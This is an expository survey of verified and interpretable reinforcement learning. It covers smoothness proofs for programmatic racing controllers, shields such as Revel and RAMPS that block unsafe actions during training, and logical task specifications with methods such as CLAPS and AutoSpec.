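The evidence for verifiability is stronger. Verma and colleagues proved that the output of their 2018 accelerator program changes smoothly, in the sense that if the last six engine-speed readings change by less than 0.006 in total, two consecutive outputs differ by less than 0.49. The program is short enough to check this by hand. It multiplies the latest reading by 3.97 and the latest change by 48.79, so the readings can shift the output by at most about (3.97 + 48.79) × 0.006 = 0.317. A switch between branches adds about 0.161, which brings the total to 0.478, just under the 0.49 bound.

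By the same arithmetic, two other published bounds do not hold for the constants as printed, though misprints may explain both. For steering, the paper gives a limit of 0.11 when the track-position readings change by less than 0.006. But in both steering programs it prints, a single change of 0.005 after steady readings would shift the output by more than 0.23. The dissertation also applies the 0.49 limit to an accelerator program with different constants, whose output could jump by about 0.70.

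The researchers also proved limits on the outputs for all normal sensor readings. Acceleration, for instance, always lies between −54.53 and 53.03. They acknowledge that these limits are not useful in TORCS, because the simulator clips the actions to a much smaller range. Verma and colleagues checked a smoothness property of a PROPEL program in 0.49 seconds with Z3, a widely used solver for logical formulas.

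These facts concern the program's outputs and don't show that the car stays on the track, since a controller can steer smoothly and still hit a wall.

The researchers' own proofs were quick, but in 2018 they believed no existing tool could verify the DDPG network in a reasonable time. It had three layers of 600 units, and they knew of tests of Reluplex, an early verifier, only on networks up to 300 units wide. Verma repeated this assessment in 2021, but the tools have since improved a great deal. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes a contest with eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), lists 13 tools. One set of problems uses image classifiers with roughly 575,000 to 1.1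 million parameters and allows about 30 seconds for each question. The racing network is of similar size, with 720,000 weights between its hidden layers. On another group of image classifiers, the winning tool settled 95% of 60,000 questions within a limit of 1,000 seconds each.

The racing network is therefore no longer too large to verify, but the properties that need proving might still be too hard. Verifying an image classifier usually means checking small changes to one picture, while a useful guarantee for a controller has to cover every situation it could meet. The competition's problems of that second kind use networks with only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs, while the racing network has 29 inputs. Proving smoothness also requires comparing the same network's outputs at two moments, which the competition's standard format could not express until a new version came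 out in 2026. Ladner and colleagues still call neural-network verification "an open problem". Programs are still easier to verify than neural networks, but the difference is smaller than it was in 2018.

### Measuring interpretability

Verma calls interpretability "a qualitative metric" that experiments can't easily demonstrate, and he considers his programs interpretable by design. The dissertation reports no user study, so it gives no evidence on whether an engineer with the program could predict the car's next action or find a fault better than an engineer with the network.

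Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, propose two measurements of interpretability that need no human readers. They first rewrite each policy as plain Python that performs one operation after another, so that no software library hides any of the work. They then use the time the computer takes to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of following one decision, and the size of the file as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. The two measurements can disagree. For example, a large decision tree makes a long file, but each decision uses only a few of its checks.

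The researchers applied this to policies including linear formulas, decision trees and small neural networks, all imitating larger trained networks. Trees took less time, but a small network could take up less space than a tree. No kind of policy balanced simplicity and reward best on every task. A small network did best at landing a simulated spacecraft, and a tree did best at the video game Pong. Among the networks, those that scored as more interpretable also took less time to verify, which supports the link Verma draws between interpretability and verification.

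Both measurements are only rough substitutes for a human reader, and Kohler and colleagues didn't test Verma's programs. A few lines of arithmetic would certainly score better than a network with three layers of 600 units, but their results suggest that a much smaller network would be a fairer comparison. Verma's experiments don't show whether such a network could drive as well as his programs.

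## Safety guarantees and logical task descriptions

Proving that a finished program is safe doesn't prevent crashes while the agent is still learning. Those crashes are acceptable in a racing simulator but not in a real car. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* addresses this problem with Revel.

### Revel

Revel pairs a neural network with a shield, a simpler policy that takes over when the network's proposed action could lead to danger. The engineer must supply a list of unsafe states, an initial shield that is safe but may perform badly, and a worst-case model of the environment, which gives every state that could follow a given state and action.

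The safety proof consists of a region of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe ones. The agent can never leave this region while the shield is in control. Before each action, Revel computes every state the network's choice could lead to. If they are all inside the region, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, the shield chooses the action.

Suppose a robot must not touch a wall at 10 metres, the proven region ends at 9 metres, and any move may be off by up to half a metre. At 6 metres, a proposed move of 2 metres would end between 7.5 and 8.5, so the shield allows it. At 7 metres, the same move could end at 9.5, so the shield takes over and backs the robot away.

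The proof covers only the shield and the region, so training can change the network in any way without making the agent unsafe. This matters because the verification tools of the time could not verify any of the researchers' networks within half an hour.

A fixed shield would also be safe, but a very cautious one would keep overriding the network. Revel improves the shield during training with PROPEL's update-and-project scheme. It trains a network that starts as a copy of the shield, then searches for a new shield that imitates the trained network and is still provably safe. Each shield divides the possible states into regions and uses a linear formula in each. To check a shield, the verifier computes a box that contains every state the system could reach and tests whether the box touches an unsafe state. The box may also include states the system can't reach, so the verifier can reject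 a safe shield, but it won't accept an unsafe one.

The researchers tested Revel on ten simulated tasks, including swinging up a pendulum, steering round obstacles and following another car. They built each worst-case model by hand from the physics, replacing curves with straight-line upper and lower bounds. They compared Revel with DDPG, the algorithm from the racing experiments, and with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which is designed to keep the expected amount of unsafe behaviour below a limit.

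DDPG and CPO each broke the safety rules on eight of the ten tasks. On the pendulum, CPO averaged 9,906 violations per training run and DDPG 92. On "car-racing", a task of driving round an obstacle and back, DDPG averaged 4,956 and CPO 22. The researchers give no count for Revel, which can't break the rules if the models are right. Revel roughly matched or beat DDPG's performance on seven tasks and beat a version of itself with a fixed shield on four. In the car-following task, the DDPG and CPO cars hit the car in front. The car with the fixed shield braked earliest, while Revel's closed the gap faster and still stopped in time.

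The main drawback was computing time. On eight of the tasks, finding new shields took 87% of the training time on average. In one driving task, it took about seven hours, compared with 16 minutes for training the network.

Revel's guarantee depends on the accuracy of the hand-built model. If a real road is more slippery than the model allows, the proof no longer applies. The guarantee in the experiments also covers only a fixed number of steps. The researchers list the fixed model as a limitation and warn that inexpert users who describe the environment or the safety rule badly may feel "an unwarranted sense of security".

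### RAMPS

Few engineers could write a worst-case model of a walking robot by hand. SPICE, a 2023 method by Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, learns the model from data instead. *Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding* (2026), by Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues including Verma and Anderson, extends the idea to much larger systems with a method called RAMPS.

Earlier shields usually relied on many local models, each for a small part of the range of possible states. The number of parts explodes as the number of variables grows. Cutting each variable's range in half gives 1,024 parts for ten variables and more than 10¹⁰⁴ for 348. RAMPS instead fits one linear model to the whole system:

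z′ = Az + Bu + c

Here z represents the current state, u is the action, z′ is the predicted next value of z, and A, B and c come from the data. The simpler version uses the state directly as z, while the other uses a neural network to convert the state into a larger set of features whose changes are closer to linear. This second approach is based on the Koopman operator from dynamical systems theory. RAMPS then measures the model's errors on held-out data and sets an error bound, ε, that 99% of them stay within.

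The shield uses a control barrier function, which limits how quickly the agent may approach danger. Suppose a robot's speed must stay below 10 and is now 6, a margin of 4. If at least half the margin must remain after each step, the next speed can be at most 8. With an error bound of 0.5, the predicted speed can be at most 7.5. Among the actions that meet this condition, RAMPS chooses the one closest to the network's proposal.

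A safety check sometimes needs to look more than one step ahead. A motor changes a pendulum's speed immediately, but its angle only one step later. By the time a one-step check shows the angle about to pass its limit, no action can prevent it. RAMPS therefore plans up to five steps ahead, carries out only the first action, and plans again. Errors add up, so the safety margin widens with each step. If RAMPS finds no safe plan, it switches to a backup policy.

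Ambadkar and colleagues tested RAMPS on a pendulum and four simulated walking or running robots. The largest task, SafeHumanoid, has 348 numbers in its state and 17 in its action. The table gives the average number of safety violations during training. Sauté RL, CUP and P3O are designed to maximize reward while keeping a measure of unsafe behavior low. PPO and SAC are standard algorithms for training the network inside the shield.

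| Method | Pendulum | SafeHopper | SafeCheetah | SafeAnt | SafeHumanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauté RL | 91 | 703 | 183 | 1,221 | 319 |
| CUP | 184 | 673 | 122 | 1,883 | 172 |
| P3O | 173 | 620 | 185 | 1,481 | 183 |
| SPICE with Koopman model | 87 | 459 | 169 | Failed | Failed |
| RAMPS, simple model, PPO | 69 | 193 | 7 | 162 | 137 |
| RAMPS, Koopman model, PPO | 53 | 172 | 26 | 111 | 154 |
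| RAMPS, Koopman model, SAC | 25 | 49 | 21 | 242 | 11 |

RAMPS clearly had fewer violations on the hopper, cheetah and ant, but the humanoid result is harder to interpret. Sauté RL and P3O build on PPO, so the fairest comparison is with the PPO versions of RAMPS, which had 137 and 154 violations against 172 for the best competing method. That difference is small, especially since the 137 has a standard deviation of 134. RAMPS with SAC had 11 violations, but the table has no results for SAC without a shield, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the shield. The researchers attribute the weaker PPO results to PPO's known tendency to become unstable when something overrides its actions.

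A harder version of the humanoid task, which limits 21 velocities at once, provides better evidence. RAMPS had 256 violations on it, while the methods based on a safety cost had more than 3,000. RAMPS also earned a reward of about 5,000, compared with about 500 for the others.

The shield needed less than half a millisecond per step, fast enough for real-time control. Without the allowance for model error, violations continued throughout training whatever the other settings. But a large allowance can also reduce reward. On the cheetah, the simple model had the fewest violations but earned less reward than the Koopman model, because the simple model's larger errors made the shield more conservative.

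### Proofs and estimated bounds

If Revel's model includes everything the environment can do, a violation within the time limit is impossible. RAMPS has a weaker guarantee, because its error bound ε is estimated from a finite sample and some errors will exceed it. Ambadkar and colleagues proved that the probability of staying safe for K steps is at least 1 − Kδ, where δ is the maximum chance that any one prediction is off by more than ε. The proof also assumes that the shield can find a safe plan at every step, but in the experiments it found one at more than 98% of steps, not all of them.

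This bound weakens quickly as the number of steps grows. With a million validation samples and the 99% setting, the formula gives δ ≈ 0.018, so the guaranteed probability of staying safe is about 82% for 10 steps and zero from step 56 onwards. Even with unlimited data, δ would be 0.01 and the bound would reach zero at 100 steps, while training takes many thousands. The true probability of staying safe is higher, because an error larger than ε need not cause a violation. Still, the evidence that RAMPS is safe over a long run comes much more from the experiments than from the theorem.

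The theorem also assumes that the error samples are independent and representative of future errors. As the network improves, the agent reaches situations that the earlier data didn't cover, where the model may be less accurate. RAMPS refits the model from time to time, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Revel's advantage is smaller for a real machine than for a simulator, because no one can prove that a hand-built model covers everything that might happen in the real world. With Revel, the engineer has to judge whether it does, while RAMPS at least measures how wrong its model has been.

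Both methods also leave a neural network in control most of the time. Verma's earlier work tried to make the policy readable. With a shield, the policy doesn't have to be readable, as long as people can trust the simpler component that checks its actions.

### Tasks as logical formulas

Shields prevent an agent from taking unsafe actions, but the user still has to specify the task. Tasks with several stages are awkward to describe with a reward function, so much of Verma's recent work uses logical specifications, in which the user states the task as a formula.

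SpectRL, a language that Kishor Jothimurugan, Rajeev Alur and Osbert Bastani introduced in 2019, has four basic constructions: achieve a condition, keep a condition true during a task, do one task after another, and do either of two tasks. The task "reach A, then B, and never enter C" becomes "(achieve A; achieve B) ensuring not C". A computer can turn any such formula into a graph. For this task, the graph has three points (start, A and B), with arrows from start to A and from A to B. Each arrow is a subtask in which the agent must reach one region while avoiding another. An "or" in the formula creates alternative routes through the graph.

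*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner, Verma and colleagues, 2023) used these graphs in CLAPS, a method that trains a separate neural policy for each arrow and proves a lower limit on that policy's chance of success.

The proof for each arrow uses a function that gives every state a danger score. The score is never negative, is at most 1 at the start, and is at least some larger number λ in every unsafe state. It must also fall on average at every step until the agent reaches its target. Under these conditions, the probability that the score ever reaches λ is at most 1/λ, so if λ is 100, the agent succeeds with a probability of at least 99%. The researchers improved this bound by using the fact that the score can't jump from 1 to λ in a single step and tends to shrink along the way. In their example, the 99% becomes almost 99.9%.

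CLAPS then multiplies the probabilities along a route. The researchers tested it on a square of nine rooms, where the agent has to get from one corner to the opposite one without touching a wall while random noise disturbs every move. When they tried to train and verify one policy for the whole trip, they got no guarantee. CLAPS found a route of three subtasks with proven success rates of at least 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, which gives a guarantee of about 33% for the whole trip.

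That 33% is a lower limit, and the true success rate may be much higher. None of the plotted runs hit a wall. Unlike a success rate measured in tests, the limit holds for every starting point in the starting region and for any length of time. But it requires knowing exactly how the system moves and how the noise behaves. A 33% guarantee would also be far too low for a real safety-critical system. Žikelić and colleagues acknowledge that CLAPS may fail to find a policy and that its bounds may not be tight.

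Tasks that never end, such as patrolling two rooms forever, need a richer language called linear temporal logic. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, showed that the usual way of discounting later rewards can favour the wrong policy for such tasks. Suppose one policy always reaches the goal every second step, while another has a 40% chance of getting stuck forever and otherwise reaches it at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reliable policy has a value of about 50 and the risky one 60. Their remedy discounts by the number of visits to the goal instead of by time, which raises the reliable policy's value to 100 and leaves the risky one's at 60.

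*LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (Shah, Voloshin and colleagues, 2024) added an ordinary reward to such tasks, such as one for saving energy, and gave the agent partial credit for each stage it completed. On three simulated tasks, the resulting policies completed the required circuit about twice per run on average. The 2023 method never completed it when the agent also had the ordinary reward.

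### AutoSpec

A specification can be correct and still be hard to learn from. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, give an example with nine rooms, where the agent has to reach a middle region and then a goal. The middle region includes a trap that the agent can't leave. Entering the trap completes the first subtask but makes the second impossible, and the specification doesn't distinguish the trap from the rest of the region.

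Their method, AutoSpec, runs on top of an existing learning algorithm. It looks for a subtask where the trained policy succeeds less often than the user requires, collects sample runs, and tries four changes in order:

1. Shrink the target to the part that the agent has actually reached, and remove places where runs failed from the area the agent may use.
2. Add a waypoint, based on the midpoints of successful runs.
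3. Split the starting region with a boundary between the starting points of successful and failed runs, and keep the successful side.
4. Send the agent through another region that is already in the graph.

After each change, AutoSpec retrains the policy for that subtask. It keeps the first change that brings the success rate above the required level, then updates the graph and retrains the policies. In the trap example, it compares runs starting from different parts of the middle region and removes the part containing the trap.

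The researchers proved that, for all four changes, any run that satisfies the refined task also satisfies the original one. An agent that reaches the smaller middle region, for example, has also reached the original region that contains it. Similarly, a smaller target or safe area makes the task stricter, a waypoint adds a requirement, and a detour has to end at the same target without leaving the original safe area. The proof guarantees only this relationship between the two tasks, and the success rates below come from test runs.

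In separate tests, shrinking a goal that included a trap raised the success rate from 15% to 85%, adding a waypoint raised it from 20% to 90%, and splitting the starting region raised it from 40% to 80%. In randomly generated mazes of 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised the success rate of DIRL, an existing algorithm, from about 20% to 60%. Average training time rose from 240 to 390 seconds. AutoSpec also found useful changes for a simulated robot arm that had to reach around an invisible wall.

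AutoSpec failed with another algorithm, LSTS, which spreads its training across all the subtasks at once. LSTS never completed some of them, so AutoSpec had no successful runs to work from. The researchers acknowledge that AutoSpec can help an agent that sometimes succeeds, but not one that always fails.

AutoSpec also conflicts with the aim of Revel and RAMPS, because it finds dangerous places by letting the agent fail in them. That is fine in a simulator, but on a real robot AutoSpec would need a shield, which might prevent the failures AutoSpec learns from.

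### Ambadkar's next aims

In his AIhub interview, Ambadkar said he wants to extend barrier functions to agents that see through a camera. RAMPS needs safety rules about measurable quantities such as joint speeds, but these agents receive only pixels, and no one can write a rule like "stay a metre from the wall" directly in terms of pixels. He also wants to use formal methods to warn an agent of approaching danger, since at present it often gets a safety signal only after it has broken a rule.

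The group wants to test its methods on real robots. Ambadkar also works on agents with several objectives, whose policies adjust to how much the user says each objective matters. He wants to try steering large language models by changing some of their properties or adding neurosymbolic parts. These are a doctoral student's plans, and none of the paper titles on Verma's ML Anthology page mentions language models.
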